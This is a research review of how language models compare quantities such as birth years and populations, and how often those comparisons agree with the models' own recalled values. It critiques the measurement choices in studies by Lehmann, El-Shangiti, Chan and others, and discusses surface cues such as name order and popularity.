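Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether models can break a question into the right steps. They gave a model the question and a set of passages, and told it to write out the sub-questions, the answers and which steps depend on which. The question about Einstein and Lincoln has two dependencies, because the final comparison depends on both birth dates. A question comparing the birth dates of two films' directors has four, because each birth date also depends on knowing who the director is.

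Their edge measure is the share of these dependencies that the model's breakdown contains. A dependency counts if a program finds both steps in the breakdown by similar wording and a path leads from one to the other in the right direction. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, scored 0.976 on 170 comparison questions and 0.308 on 168 bridge-comparison questions.

The low score does not mean that the model answered 69% of the bridge-comparison questions incorrectly, because a model that treats "When was the director of La La Land born?" as a single step loses at least one dependency even if it gives the right date. Not every model had this difficulty. Qwen3-32B scored 0.923 over all 498 questions in the sample, so it must have scored at least 0.77 on the bridge-comparison questions, even if it was perfect on every other type.

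In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) examined the written reasoning of six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They defined a hop as a step that takes evidence from a new document. Human annotators judged whether each answer had exactly the required number of hops, all of them correct. Depending on the model, 94% to 100% of answers to bridge-comparison questions met this standard, but only 50% to 68% of answers to comparison questions did.

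Yadav and colleagues count an answer as flawed if the model consults an unnecessary document, and they found that this happened often on comparison questions. The measure used by Liu and colleagues does not penalize extra steps as long as the required ones are present. The source of the questions may also matter. Yadav and colleagues took their bridge-comparison questions mainly from 2WikiMultiHopQA, on which all six models did well, while many of the comparison questions came from HotpotQA, where unnecessary hops were most common. The samples were also small, at about 180 questions per model across all question types and three datasets. *HopWeaver* (2025) notes that the third dataset, MuSiQue, has no separate set of comparison questions.

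### Why these scores do not measure agreement

Questions in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HieraDate usually come with passages, so a model's answers are weak evidence of whether its comparisons match what it learned in training. Researchers can leave the passages out, but the published scores for systems that had them do not apply to models tested without them.

Guessing also inflates scores on comparison questions. A model that correctly compares the two values in half the questions and guesses on the rest scores 75%.

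Randomly drawn pairs rarely have close values. If birth years were spread evenly over 200 years, only about 5% of random pairs would be within five years of each other. Most pairs are far enough apart that noisy recall would rarely reverse their order, so it could not explain frequent disagreement. Frequent agreement would be less informative, because a model could order the deaths of van Haecht and Backes from a vague sense that one was an old master and the other a modern pianist.

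The way Ho and colleagues chose their test questions introduces a different bias. They ran a model that looks for the answer in a single paragraph on all the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, moved those it solved into the training data, and drew the development and test sets from the rest. If that model relied on surface cues, the test set contains mainly comparisons for which those cues suggest the wrong answer. A later model that follows the same cues could score below 50%. Ho and colleagues' own baseline answered only 26.5% of the comparison questions in the test set exactly right, though some of its wrong answers may have named neither option. Agreement measured on these questions could also be lower than on random pairs.

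Finally, scoring against the true answer misses cases where a model's wrong comparison agrees with the wrong values it recalled, as with the invented pair Ekman and Farr. To measure the agreement rate, a researcher has to keep the dates the model gave and check its comparison against those instead of the dataset's answer key.

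## Cases where comparisons are less accurate than the recalled values

Language models often answer a comparison question wrongly even though the two values they recall would give the right answer. Lehmann and colleagues found this across ten models, and other researchers found it with birth years, basketball players' heights and facts about invented people. The size of the effect is less certain, because several of Lehmann and colleagues' choices in recording answers favour the recalled values.

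### Ten attributes and ten models

Lehmann and colleagues took the entities and their true values from Wikidata. For each attribute, they started with up to 1,000 entities with the most-viewed pages, so the questions are mostly about well-known entities.

| Things compared | Number | Comparison questions ask which has | Recall questions ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical elements | 118 | the higher atomic number | the atomic number |
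| Buildings | 1,000 | the greater height | the height in metres |
| Cities | 1,000 | the larger population | the population including the metropolitan area |
| Countries | 196 | the larger population | the population in 2023 |
| Mountains | 997 | the higher elevation | the height above sea level in metres |
| Chili peppers | 45 | the higher Scoville rating (spiciness) | the Scoville rating |
| People | 999 | more social media followers | the total number of followers |
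| Rivers | 999 | the greater length | the length in kilometres |
| Stadiums | 999 | more seats | the seating capacity |
| Universities | 1,000 | more students | the number of students |

To form pairs, they sorted the things by true value, split the list into a lower and an upper half, and gave each thing one random partner from each half. The 118 elements therefore yield 236 pairs, and at 12 comparison prompts per pair, the elements alone required 2,832 comparison prompts. Each thing also went into three recall prompts.

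The method produces the same spread of gaps as random pairing, because a random partner is equally likely to come from either half. The two halves were meant to supply both near-ties and easy cases, but partners are on average a third of the ranking apart, and only about one pair in ten is separated by less than 5% of the ranking. Noisy recall should therefore reverse few of these pairs, except where values bunch together, as when two buildings many places apart in the ranking differ by only a few metres.

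All ten models have publicly available parameters, and they range from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (B below stands for billion):

- Llama 3, from Meta: 1B and 8B
- OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI: 1B, 7B and 32B
- Qwen3, from Alibaba: 1.7B, 8B and 32B
- Mistral, from the French company of that name: 7B and 24B

The models had a standing instruction to answer as briefly as possible and to give only the name in a comparison, so their answers in the main experiment were direct.

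### Implied accuracy was higher throughout

Averaged over the ten attributes, the answers implied by models' recalled values were consistently more accurate than their direct comparisons, a difference Lehmann and colleagues call substantial. The smallest models' comparisons were barely more accurate than coin flips, and comparison accuracy rose with model size.

Implied accuracy followed model size less closely. The values recalled by Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B put pairs in the right order more often than those of much bigger models, but their comparisons were less accurate. Their agreement rates were surprisingly low, though a large gap between the two accuracies makes low agreement unavoidable.

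Lehmann and colleagues also measured the error in the recalled numbers. They divided each error by the average of the recalled and true values, giving a score that ranges from 0 for a perfect answer to 2 at worst. A model that puts a 3,000 km river at 1,000 km scores 1. All models did best on atomic numbers and worst on follower counts, and larger models tended to have somewhat smaller errors. This is compatible with the results for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, because a recalled number can move closer to the truth without changing the order of any pair.

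Some of the deficit comes from the direction of the question. Comparisons tended to be less accurate when the prompt asked for the smaller thing, although the difference shrank as model size increased and was negligible for Qwen3-32B. Direction doesn't affect implied accuracy, because the same two recalled numbers answer both "which is longer?" and "which is shorter?" Rewording a question without changing its direction mattered less, and all three wordings produced the same choice for most pairs.

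Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the larger models compare more accurately because they use their knowledge better, not because they have more of it. When models did not use their recalled values, they mostly followed surface cues such as the order of the names.

### What the measurement choices could change

The recalled values had an advantage over the comparisons because, when a reply contained more than one number, the program kept the one closest to the truth. This does no harm if the other number is a year, but if a model gives two possible lengths for a river, the program keeps the more accurate guess.

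In the extreme case where every reply contains two independent guesses, each with a standard deviation of 5 units, keeping the guess nearer the truth cuts the standard deviation to about 3. For two things 5 units apart, implied accuracy then rises from 76% to about 88%, although the model knows nothing more. The real effect must be much smaller, since the models had instructions to be brief, but Lehmann and colleagues do not report how many replies contained more than one number. Keeping only the first number in each reply would be a simple check.

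Choosing the most confident of three recalled numbers may also raise implied accuracy, whereas comparison accuracy is an average over all 12 prompts, including the bad ones. Both choices could therefore exaggerate the main result, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. If the smallest models compared things by recalling both values, losing these advantages would put their comparison accuracy somewhat below their implied accuracy, but not close to 50%.

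In the city questions, only the recall prompts include the metropolitan area. Lehmann and colleagues print a true value of about 674,000 for Palermo, which is the population of the city proper. If the rest of the answer key is like this, a model that correctly recalls metropolitan populations will sometimes be marked wrong on the order of two cities, which lowers implied accuracy. So the mismatch can't explain why implied accuracy was higher, and any false contradictions it creates affect only one of the ten attributes.

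Missing answers are a bigger concern. The models differed widely in how many samples they lost by giving no usable number or no usable comparison.

| Model | No usable number | No usable comparison | Dropped, average | Dropped, worst attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | 3.7% | 2.1% | 5.8% | 19.3% |
| OLMo2-1B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
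| OLMo2-7B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 11.4% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| OLMo2-32B | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The two models that beat larger ones on implied accuracy, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, also have the most dropped samples. Llama3-8B probably failed to give a number mainly for things it knew little about. If its recalled values ordered 85% of the remaining pairs correctly and would have done no better than chance on the missing 11.4%, its implied accuracy over all pairs would be 81%, and a lead of up to four points over a larger model would disappear. Mistral-7B is harder to judge because, in its dropped samples, it usually gave the numbers but failed to name one of the two things when comparing them.

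The three largest models also ran with lower-precision parameters than the others, which may have slightly reduced their accuracy. The finding that implied accuracy need not rise with model size is therefore the least secure result. Dropped samples hardly affect the main result, since implied accuracy was also higher for models that lost almost no samples, such as Mistral-24B and OLMo2-1B.

The results also apply only to prompts without worked examples. In preliminary trials, Lehmann and colleagues found that adding a few examples partly reduced the influence of surface cues. They did not test models trained specifically to rank things.

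### Birth years, death years and latitudes

El-Shangiti and colleagues tested birth years, which are not among the ten attributes, in 2024. They asked Llama 3 8B for the values of 5,000 people and places from Wikidata and discarded those it got wrong. From the rest, they made 5,000 yes/no comparison questions for each attribute. Implied accuracy is therefore 100% for these pairs.

| Attribute | Recall accuracy, ten wordings | Comparison accuracy, ten wordings | Average comparison accuracy |
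|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 66.0% to 72.3% | 50.0% to 75.6% | 63.4% |
| Death year | 60.1% to 67.0% | 50.1% to 74.8% | 55.7% |
| Latitude | 47.6% to 72.0% | 37.8% to 56.0% | 50.8% |

Even with the best of ten wordings, then, the model contradicted its recalled values on about a quarter of the birth and death comparisons and 44% of the latitude comparisons. (For latitude, a recalled value counted as correct if it matched to the whole degree.)

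Some of the correct recalls were surely lucky, but luck is a poor explanation for so many wrong comparisons. If a model recalled 72% of birth years exactly and its errors followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be less than half a year, and the model would hardly ever put two randomly chosen people in the wrong order. The real errors probably include a few very large ones, for people the model confuses with someone else. The filter is most likely to remove these people.

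The scoring may have made the comparisons look worse than they were. El-Shangiti and colleagues required an exact match with the expected word, and some prompts asked for "True" or "False", or "Correct" or "Incorrect", instead of "Yes" or "No". A second model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored between 4% and 9% on the four birth prompts of this kind. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so most of these replies were probably in the wrong format. Llama 3 8B did well on some of the same prompts, including 74.5% on one, so format is not its main problem. But ten of its thirty comparison scores are within half a point of 50%, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer if half the correct answers were yes.

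Mistral 7B recalled 73% to 75% of birth years. When it compared people whose birth years it had recalled correctly, it was right 50% to 67% of the time.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar failure in GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. From a collection of Wikipedia biographies, they selected 4,779 people whose full birth dates GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, gave correctly. GPT-4 recalled 99% of these dates correctly. They then asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about whether one person was born before another, using 1,000 random pairs from each of two birth periods. Its accuracy was 71.1% for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for people born between 1900 and 1910, for whom they put the guessing baseline at 54.5%.

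Under the noisy-recall model, if births are spread evenly over each period, a language model whose recalled years have errors with a standard deviation of about 19 years would score 71% on the longer period and 55% on the shorter one. GPT-4's comparisons were about that accurate, even though it could give nearly all the dates to the day. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest instead that GPT-4's accuracy depended on how many relevant examples its training text contained.

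Only OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, so Allen-Zhu and Li also trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had five differently worded biographies, which gave a birth date, a field of study and four other facts. The models were then trained to make comparisons using up to half of the people and tested on the other half. They recalled birth months almost perfectly and fields of study 98% of the time. After comparison training on 50,000 people, a model built like GPT-2 was right about 86% of the time on whose birth month came later in the year. It was right only 54% of the time on whose field was "luckier" in an invented ranking of 100 fields, against 50.5% for guessing. A larger model, trained on biographies of 5 million invented people and on comparisons using 2.5 million of them, reached 70% to 73% on the same task. Allen-Zhu and Li describe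 that result as barely better than guessing, but it is about 20 percentage points better. The luckiness test is also hard because a model has to work out the ranking from the training comparisons, whereas anyone comparing birth years already knows the order of the numbers.

### Sorting by value and sorting by comparison

A program can use a language model to sort a list either by asking for each item's value and sorting the numbers itself, or by asking the model to compare items and building the order from the answers. In *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both methods with Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

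One comparison method is quicksort. The program picks one item, has the model compare every other item with it, splits the list into the items above and below it, and repeats the procedure on each part. Another version has the model make additional comparisons between each item and a few others, and takes a vote when the answers conflict.

They scored the sorted lists with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect list scores 1, a completely reversed list −1, and a random one about 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the wrong order is

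(1 − τ)/2.

Sorting a list of 200 NBA players by recalled height was the most accurate method for all three models, even though the comparison prompts left room for some reasoning before the answer.

On a list of countries by population, GPT-5 mini scored 0.996 when the program sorted its recalled values and 0.990 with the voting version of quicksort. Recalled values put 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order, and comparisons put 0.5% in the wrong order. For a list of 200 countries, which has 19,900 pairs, this would be about 40 misordered pairs with recalled values and 100 with comparisons. Country populations vary so widely that both methods score almost perfectly, which leaves little room for a difference between them.

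The results for the other two models were mixed. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.975 with its recalled populations, and no comparison method scored above 0.969. But with Claude Haiku 4.5, two comparison methods reached 0.98, the same as recall with a web search. Recall without the search was not among its three best methods, so this model's comparisons seem to have been at least as accurate as its recalled values.

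These scores measure accuracy, not agreement. GPT-5 mini's two lists of countries are both so accurate that they must agree on between 99.3% and 99.7% of pairs, so the distinction hardly matters for them. The two lists of basketball players could differ much more.

The accuracy of a sorted list can also differ from the accuracy of the comparisons used to make it. Quicksort needs about 1,600 comparisons to sort 200 players, and it infers the order of the remaining 18,300 pairs. If the model wrongly places a short player above the first player picked, he ends up above everyone in the lower part of the list, so one mistake can put dozens of pairs in the wrong order. Zhao and colleagues found that the voting version beat ordinary quicksort on the basketball players with all three models, which suggests that some of the deficit came from such mistakes spreading. Sorting by recalled height is less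 vulnerable to this because a slightly wrong height moves a player only a few places.

### Newer models

The newest models in these studies date from 2025. Lehmann and colleagues presented their results at a conference in March 2026, but the models they tested came out in 2024 and 2025, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. In their November 2026 review, Attia and Chudziak still cited that study for the finding that recalled values order things more accurately than direct comparisons do. Comparison accuracy rose with model size in the study, so the gap between comparisons and recalled values may well be smaller in today's best models, but a literature search found no study that measures comparison accuracy, implied accuracy and agreement on the frontier models of 2026.

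## What the comparison follows when it contradicts the values

Lehmann and colleagues found that many comparisons that contradict a model's recalled values are not random but follow surface cues. The smallest models' choices fit these cues better than they fit the recalled values, while the largest models follow their recalled values more often.

### Three surface cues

Mention order is the simplest cue: a model may favour the name that comes first in the question or the one that comes second.

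Lehmann and colleagues measured popularity with QRank, which ranks Wikidata entries by page views. A model that treats fame as a sign of size picks the city with more page views as the larger one. People do something similar. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* describes the recognition heuristic, by which someone who has heard of Milan but not Modena infers that Milan has more inhabitants. The heuristic applies only when one of the names is unfamiliar, whereas a language model could favour the more familiar of two names it has seen many times.

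The last cue is word association, or how close a name is to words such as "longest". Lehmann and colleagues measured it with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. For rivers, they averaged the vectors of "longest", "largest", "broadest", "deep" and "big" to get v⁺, and those of "shortest", "smallest", "shallow", "narrow" and "tiny" to get v⁻. A river with vector e then has the score

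cos(e, v⁺ − v⁻),

which is higher the more closely e points in the direction from the "small" words to the "large" ones. The embeddings came from an existing collection, not from the models under test, so the score is only a rough stand-in for the associations a model has learned.

Popularity and word association are hard to separate from knowledge because they often favour the right answer. In Lehmann and colleagues' data, they pointed to the thing with the higher value in these shares of pairs:

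| Attribute | Popularity | Word association |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic number | 24% | 50% |
| Building height | 50% | 55% |
| City population | 63% | 61% |
| Country population | 68% | 68% |
| Mountain elevation | 56% | 52% |
| Social media followers | 58% | 52% |
| Chili pepper spiciness | 61% | 58% |
| River length | 61% | 54% |
| Stadium capacity | 65% | 51% |
| University enrolment | 61% | 55% |

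A model could therefore get 68% of the country comparisons right by always treating the more popular country as the larger one, without knowing any populations. The same rule would fail on atomic numbers, because popular elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen have low ones.

*LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing models' knowledge to their training text, notes that page views, which it treats as the standard measure of popularity, correlate with how well models recall facts. Pairs of popular things may therefore have both a strong popularity cue and unusually accurate recalled values.

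### The balanced subset and the risk ratio

To separate the cues, Lehmann and colleagues selected a subset of answers in which each cue favours the larger thing exactly half the time, whatever the other cues do. They gave every answer four yes/no labels:

- The larger thing is the more popular one.
- The larger thing comes first in the prompt.
- The larger thing has the stronger association with "large" words.
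- The model's recalled numbers put the pair in the right order.

Four two-valued labels make 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or cells. For each wording of the question, answers were drawn at random from the larger cells so that every cell had as many as the smallest.

Suppose the question is "Which river is longer?" and the smallest cell contains 10 answers. The subset then has 160 answers, and each label applies to 80 of them. The following results are invented.

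| Label | Right answers when it applies | Right answers when it does not | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer river comes first | 60 of 80 | 30 of 80 | 2.00 |
| Recalled lengths in the right order | 54 of 80 | 36 of 80 | 1.50 |
| Longer river is more popular | 48 of 80 | 42 of 80 | 1.14 |

The risk ratio is the model's accuracy when the label applies divided by its accuracy when it does not, so a ratio of 1 means the label makes no difference. A model would produce the ratio of 2 for order if it named the first river on 37.5% of prompts regardless of the correct answer and got 60% of the others right.

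A ratio of 1.5 for the recalled lengths is modest. The model's comparison agrees with its recalled lengths on the 54 pairs where both are right and the 44 where both are wrong, which is 98 of 160, or 61%. A model that always followed its recalled lengths would get no answers right when they were in the wrong order, so its ratio would be infinite. (The 61% is not the model's usual agreement rate, because the subset deliberately contains many more pairs with wrongly ordered values than the full data.)

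Lehmann and colleagues found these ratios across their ten models:

- **Order:** almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B. Order was the strongest surface cue in every model, and in most small and mid-sized models it mattered more than the recalled numbers.
- **Popularity:** about 1.1 to 1.25.
- **Word association:** about 1.05 to 1.15.
- **The model's own numbers:** about 1.5 in the largest models.

The order effect can favour either the first or the second name, depending on the model and on whether the question asks for the larger or the smaller thing. Lehmann and colleagues therefore report the ratio or its inverse, whichever is above 1. *AudioJudge* (2025) describes a similar reversal in GPT-4o-Audio, an OpenAI model that takes speech as input. The model tended to favour the first of two clips when judging speech quality, but when asked which clip was faster, it chose the second in both orders for 49.2%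 of pairs.

Lehmann and colleagues point out that comparing the ratios across models is risky. A gain of 15 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.5 if accuracy rises from 30% to 45%, but only 1.25 if it rises from 60% to 75%. The same problem weakens their observation that the ratio for recalled numbers grows with model size.

The subset also does not balance the value gap. Even a model whose comparisons used separate estimates would probably be more accurate when its recalled numbers were in the right order, because comparison and recall are both less reliable on close pairs. Part of the 1.5 ratio may therefore reflect easier pairs. A fairly weak hidden factor could explain the smaller ratios for popularity and association. The order result is the most secure, because researchers can swap the names without changing anything else.

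The subset is also very small for some attributes. For countries, it contains between 77 and 288 of about 4,700 answers per model. These are split across 96 groups (sixteen cells by six wordings), so many groups have only one answer. Lehmann and colleagues pooled the attributes for their main ratios, so these are more reliable than the results for countries alone.

The order effect is probably smaller in newer models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that moved the right answer among the four positions of multiple-choice questions. This changed Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy considerably and Qwen3-32B's less, while the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2 was much more stable. However, the questions did not involve comparing two values.

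### Predicting choices from the cues alone

Lehmann and colleagues also tested how well the three cues together predict a model's choice. They used logistic regression, which predicts a two-way outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The inputs were whether the first-named thing is more popular than the second and whether it is more strongly associated with "large" words. A constant term captured any general preference for the first or second name. They fitted a separate regression for each model, attribute and wording, and tested it on answers not used to fit it.

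They compared the regression on the cues with simply predicting that the model picks whichever thing its recalled numbers favour. The accuracy of that simpler prediction is, by definition, the agreement rate. For the smallest models, the regression was more accurate. It correctly predicted 59% of Llama3-1B's choices and 60% of OLMo2-1B's on average, so their agreement rates must have been lower. For larger models, the recalled numbers were the better predictor, but the regression still correctly predicted 64% to 65% of the three largest models' choices.

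On atomic numbers, the regression predicted 74% to 75% of the three largest models' choices. It would do about as well on a model that always compared atomic numbers correctly, because the less popular element has the higher number in 76% of pairs, and the regression can learn to pick it. These figures therefore do not mean that large models rely heavily on cues. OLMo2-7B provides better evidence that models use cues, because the regression predicted 80% of that model's choices on social media followers, even though choosing by popularity would be right in only 58% of those pairs.

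Lehmann and colleagues then sorted the answers by which of the two predictions they matched. They number the cases 1 to 4, in the order shown here, and this report adds the names.

| Case | Matches the recalled numbers? | Matches the cue prediction? | Lehmann and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | Yes | No | The model used its numbers |
| Both | Yes | Yes | It used its numbers or the cues |
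| Cues only | No | Yes | It used the cues |
| Neither | No | No | Noise, or something not measured |

Small models such as Llama3-1B and OLMo2-1B gave more cues-only answers than numbers-only answers, while the largest models gave more numbers-only answers. This restates the regression result rather than independently supporting it. Answers that match both predictions count equally for each, so the cues predict better exactly when cues-only answers outnumber numbers-only answers.

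Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had low comparison accuracy because they often followed cues that contradicted the numbers they recalled. In general, answers that agreed with the cues but not with the recalled numbers were mostly wrong, as they must be if those numbers were mostly right.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that numbers and cues together explain most choices, because few answers matched neither prediction. But many answers would match at least one prediction by chance. Each question has two possible answers, so an answer can match neither prediction only when both predictions favour the other option. If the predictions agree on half the questions, a model choosing at random would match neither on 25% of questions, and the other 75% would count as explained. The smallest model had a high share of answers that matched neither, which suggests that many of its answers were close to random.

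When an answer matched both predictions, Lehmann and colleagues swapped the two names and asked again. For OLMo2-32B and Mistral-24B, about half of these answers still matched both predictions, and about 30% now matched only the recalled numbers. The recalled numbers do not depend on the order of the names, so these models must have picked the same item both times in about 80% of cases. Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo2-7B more often changed their answer in the way the cues predicted.

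### When large models follow their numbers

Lehmann and colleagues compared pairs with numbers-only answers to pairs with cues-only answers to find out when models follow their numbers. The measures included the gap between the recalled values, the errors in those values and how much the values changed with the wording. All were on a logarithmic scale, so the gap reflects how many times larger one value is than the other.

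They report each difference as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

d = (m₁ − m₃)/√((s₁² + s₃²)/2).

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation for the numbers-only pairs, and m₃ and s₃ are those for the cues-only pairs. For the gap between recalled values, d was about 0.04 at 1 billion parameters and 0.79 at 32 billion. If the gaps in both groups follow bell curves, a random numbers-only pair has a wider gap than a random cues-only pair 51% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 71% of the time at 32 billion. The size of the gap made a clear difference to what the largest models followed but almost none to what the smallest followed.

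The recalled values behind cues-only answers also tended to be less accurate and to vary more with the wording. This difference, too, was greatest in the largest models. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that large models choose between two strategies, using the recalled values when these are reliable and surface cues otherwise. They suggest that this is a form of metacognition, meaning that the models can judge their own knowledge.

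### Choosing a strategy or adding up evidence

A model could produce the same pattern without choosing between strategies. Suppose it always adds a fixed bias from the cues to the difference between two noisy values, and answers according to the total. The cues would then determine the answer when the values are close, but a large difference between the values would outweigh them.

For example, suppose the question is "Who was born first?" and the noisy-recall model has a standard deviation of 5 years for each birth year, plus a 5-year bias towards choosing the person named first.

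| Value gap | Right when the older person comes first | Right when the older person comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80% | 29% |
| 5 years | 92% | 50% |
| 10 years | 98% | 76% |
| 20 years | Almost 100% | 98% |

This model seems to follow the order of the names on pairs a year apart and the birth years on pairs 20 years apart. If the errors and the push were both ten times as large, accuracy with the older person second would rise only from 24% at a one-year gap to 34% at a twenty-year gap. The gap would then hardly affect what the model appeared to follow, as in the smallest models. Smaller errors and a weaker push in larger models could therefore explain why Cohen's d changes with model size.

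Adding also explains why cues-only answers are more common when the recalled values are unstable. Noisy recall makes contradictions more likely, and the push from the cues makes the comparison more likely to give the answer they favour when a contradiction occurs. This explanation doesn't require the model to judge whether its values are reliable.

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found evidence that models add cues together in a related task. They asked seven models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" and measured how strongly each model preferred one answer. For one 4-billion-parameter model comparing metric lengths, the true difference between the lengths explained 69% of the variation in preference overall, but only 2% when the lengths were nearly equal. A weighted sum of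 two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82% overall and 76% when the lengths were nearly equal. The prompts contained both quantities, though, so this shows how models combine cues when they do not have to recall them.

El-Shangiti and colleagues provide evidence that recalled values can influence a comparison. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they found a direction in the models' internal activity that tracks birth year. Shifting the activity at the second person's name along this direction, as if that person had been born in a different year, changed the models' answers more often than shifting it in a random direction. However, they identified the direction using only comparisons that the models had answered correctly, so the result does not show how often birth years influence wrong answers.

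Models that judge which of two answers is better are also influenced by both quality and order. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, states that the order of the answers matters most when they are close in quality. *AudioJudge* reports the same for speech clips. This pattern is consistent with a model that adds the effects of quality and order, but also with one that switches to surface cues whenever a comparison is difficult.

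*OSCAR* (2026), a method for correcting such judges' rankings, assumes that quality and position add up. With a quality gap x in favour of the answer shown first, the judge picks that answer with probability

1/(1 + e^−(γx + β)),

where γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality and β is the push towards the first position. If an analysis leaves out position, it underestimates γ. In one calculation with a true sensitivity of 1, the estimate fell to 0.08 when β was 4, a push strong enough to make the judge pick the first of two equally good answers 98% of the time. By the same reasoning, low agreement over both orders of the names does not mean that a model ignores its values. They may contribute to every comparison and lose to a strong preference for one position.

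Researchers could also use this equation to test the two explanations by recording the probability a model gives to each name. Lehmann and colleagues recorded only which thing the model named. If values and cues add up, swapping the order of the names should change the log-odds by about 2β on every pair, including pairs for which the model's choice stays the same. If a model ignores order whenever it uses its values, swapping should not change the log-odds on those pairs.

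Psychologists have debated a similar question about people. According to one theory, called "take the best", people stop at the first cue that favours either option; according to another, they weigh all the available information. *Evidence accumulation in decision making* (2004) treats both as a single process of gathering evidence that can stop earlier or later, so different settings of the same process can look like different strategies. Lehmann and colleagues' results are compatible with a choice of strategy, but adding up the evidence accounts for them without assuming that the model can judge its own knowledge.

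### How these preferences develop in training

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found that during training, models first pick the more frequently mentioned thing, then choose by position in the prompt, and only later, if at all, pick the right answer.

One of the questions is whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears 211.5 million times in the training text and Brazil 67.3 million times, so a model that picks the more frequent name answers France, and so does a model that favours the first name. The right answer is Brazil. Frequency is often a useful guide, though, because larger countries generally get more mentions.

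At many points during training, Chan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the model's choices. Its inputs were the ratio of how often the two things had been mentioned so far, the ratio of their true values, and a constant term for position. They then removed one input at a time and measured how much worse the regression predicted the choices. The input whose removal worsened the predictions most defined the current phase.

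For their controlled experiments, Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch. These models were too small to learn the comparisons from ordinary text, so the researchers mixed in sentences that named the larger of two countries. They varied the share of these sentences and trained each model for 7,560 steps.

| Share of comparison sentences | Follows frequency | Follows position | Picks the right answer |
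|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Early | Until the end | Never |
| 0.01% | Early | Until the end | Never |
| 0.1% | Early | Briefly | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Early | No such phase | Within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase peaked around step 200 and faded by step 1,000 in all four conditions. The phase depended on how unevenly the training text mentioned different countries. When Chan and colleagues chose text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the phase became much weaker and the model learned the right answers sooner. They had to select different documents, so a change in subject matter may have contributed.

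They then examined saved versions of OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, whose training text did not include these added sentences. On country area, all four models went through the frequency phase and then the position phase. Only the two largest then reached a phase in which the true areas best predicted their choices, the 13B model after about 1 trillion tokens and the 32B model after about 400 billion. By the end of this stage of training, accuracy was 61%, 65%, 74% and 84.5%, from smallest model to largest.

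Accuracy did not always improve with training. The 1B model answered 67% of the country questions correctly after 5 billion tokens, but only 44% after about 700 billion. A shift from following frequency to following position in the prompt would cause such a drop, because frequency, unlike position, is related to a country's area.

Even the 32B model did not learn every comparison. Chan and colleagues tested it on 18 tasks, asking for the larger and the smaller value of nine attributes. At the earliest saved point, frequency was the best predictor for 15 of the tasks. After 84 billion tokens, when asked which of two people was born more recently, the model picked whichever name came second in both orders for 72.5% of pairs. At the end of training, when asked which of two universities had more students, it still picked whichever name came first in both orders for 37.2% of pairs.

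The two studies agree well on OLMo 2 7B. Lehmann and colleagues found that its answers were especially prone to change with the order of the names, and Chan and colleagues found that it never left the position phase on country area. Lehmann and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned version, so the preference for a position seems to have persisted after that tuning.

However, Chan and colleagues used the true values in their regression, not the values the models recalled. Their last phase therefore shows that a model's comparisons have become more correct, not that they agree with its recalled values. If a model recalled the wrong areas and compared those accurately, its comparisons would agree with its recalled values, but it might never reach this phase.

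The 163-million-parameter models could also learn an order of countries without learning any areas, because the added sentences named the larger country without giving either area. In one experiment, Chan and colleagues left a fifth of the country pairs out of these sentences, and the true areas predicted the model's choices about as well on those pairs as on the rest. But the model could have worked out the missing comparisons from others involving the same countries. To trace agreement through training, researchers would also have to ask each saved version of a model for the values.

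## Cases where comparisons are more accurate than the recalled values

A model that misses two birth years by a few years each can still name the older person. Models' comparisons are commonly right more often than their exact recall, because rough values are enough to order most pairs. A much stronger claim is that comparisons can beat implied accuracy, which is how often a model's own recalled values put pairs in the correct order. Such a model would have information about the order that its recalled values don't contain. A literature search found no clear demonstration of comparisons beating implied accuracy.

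### Why comparisons often beat exact recall

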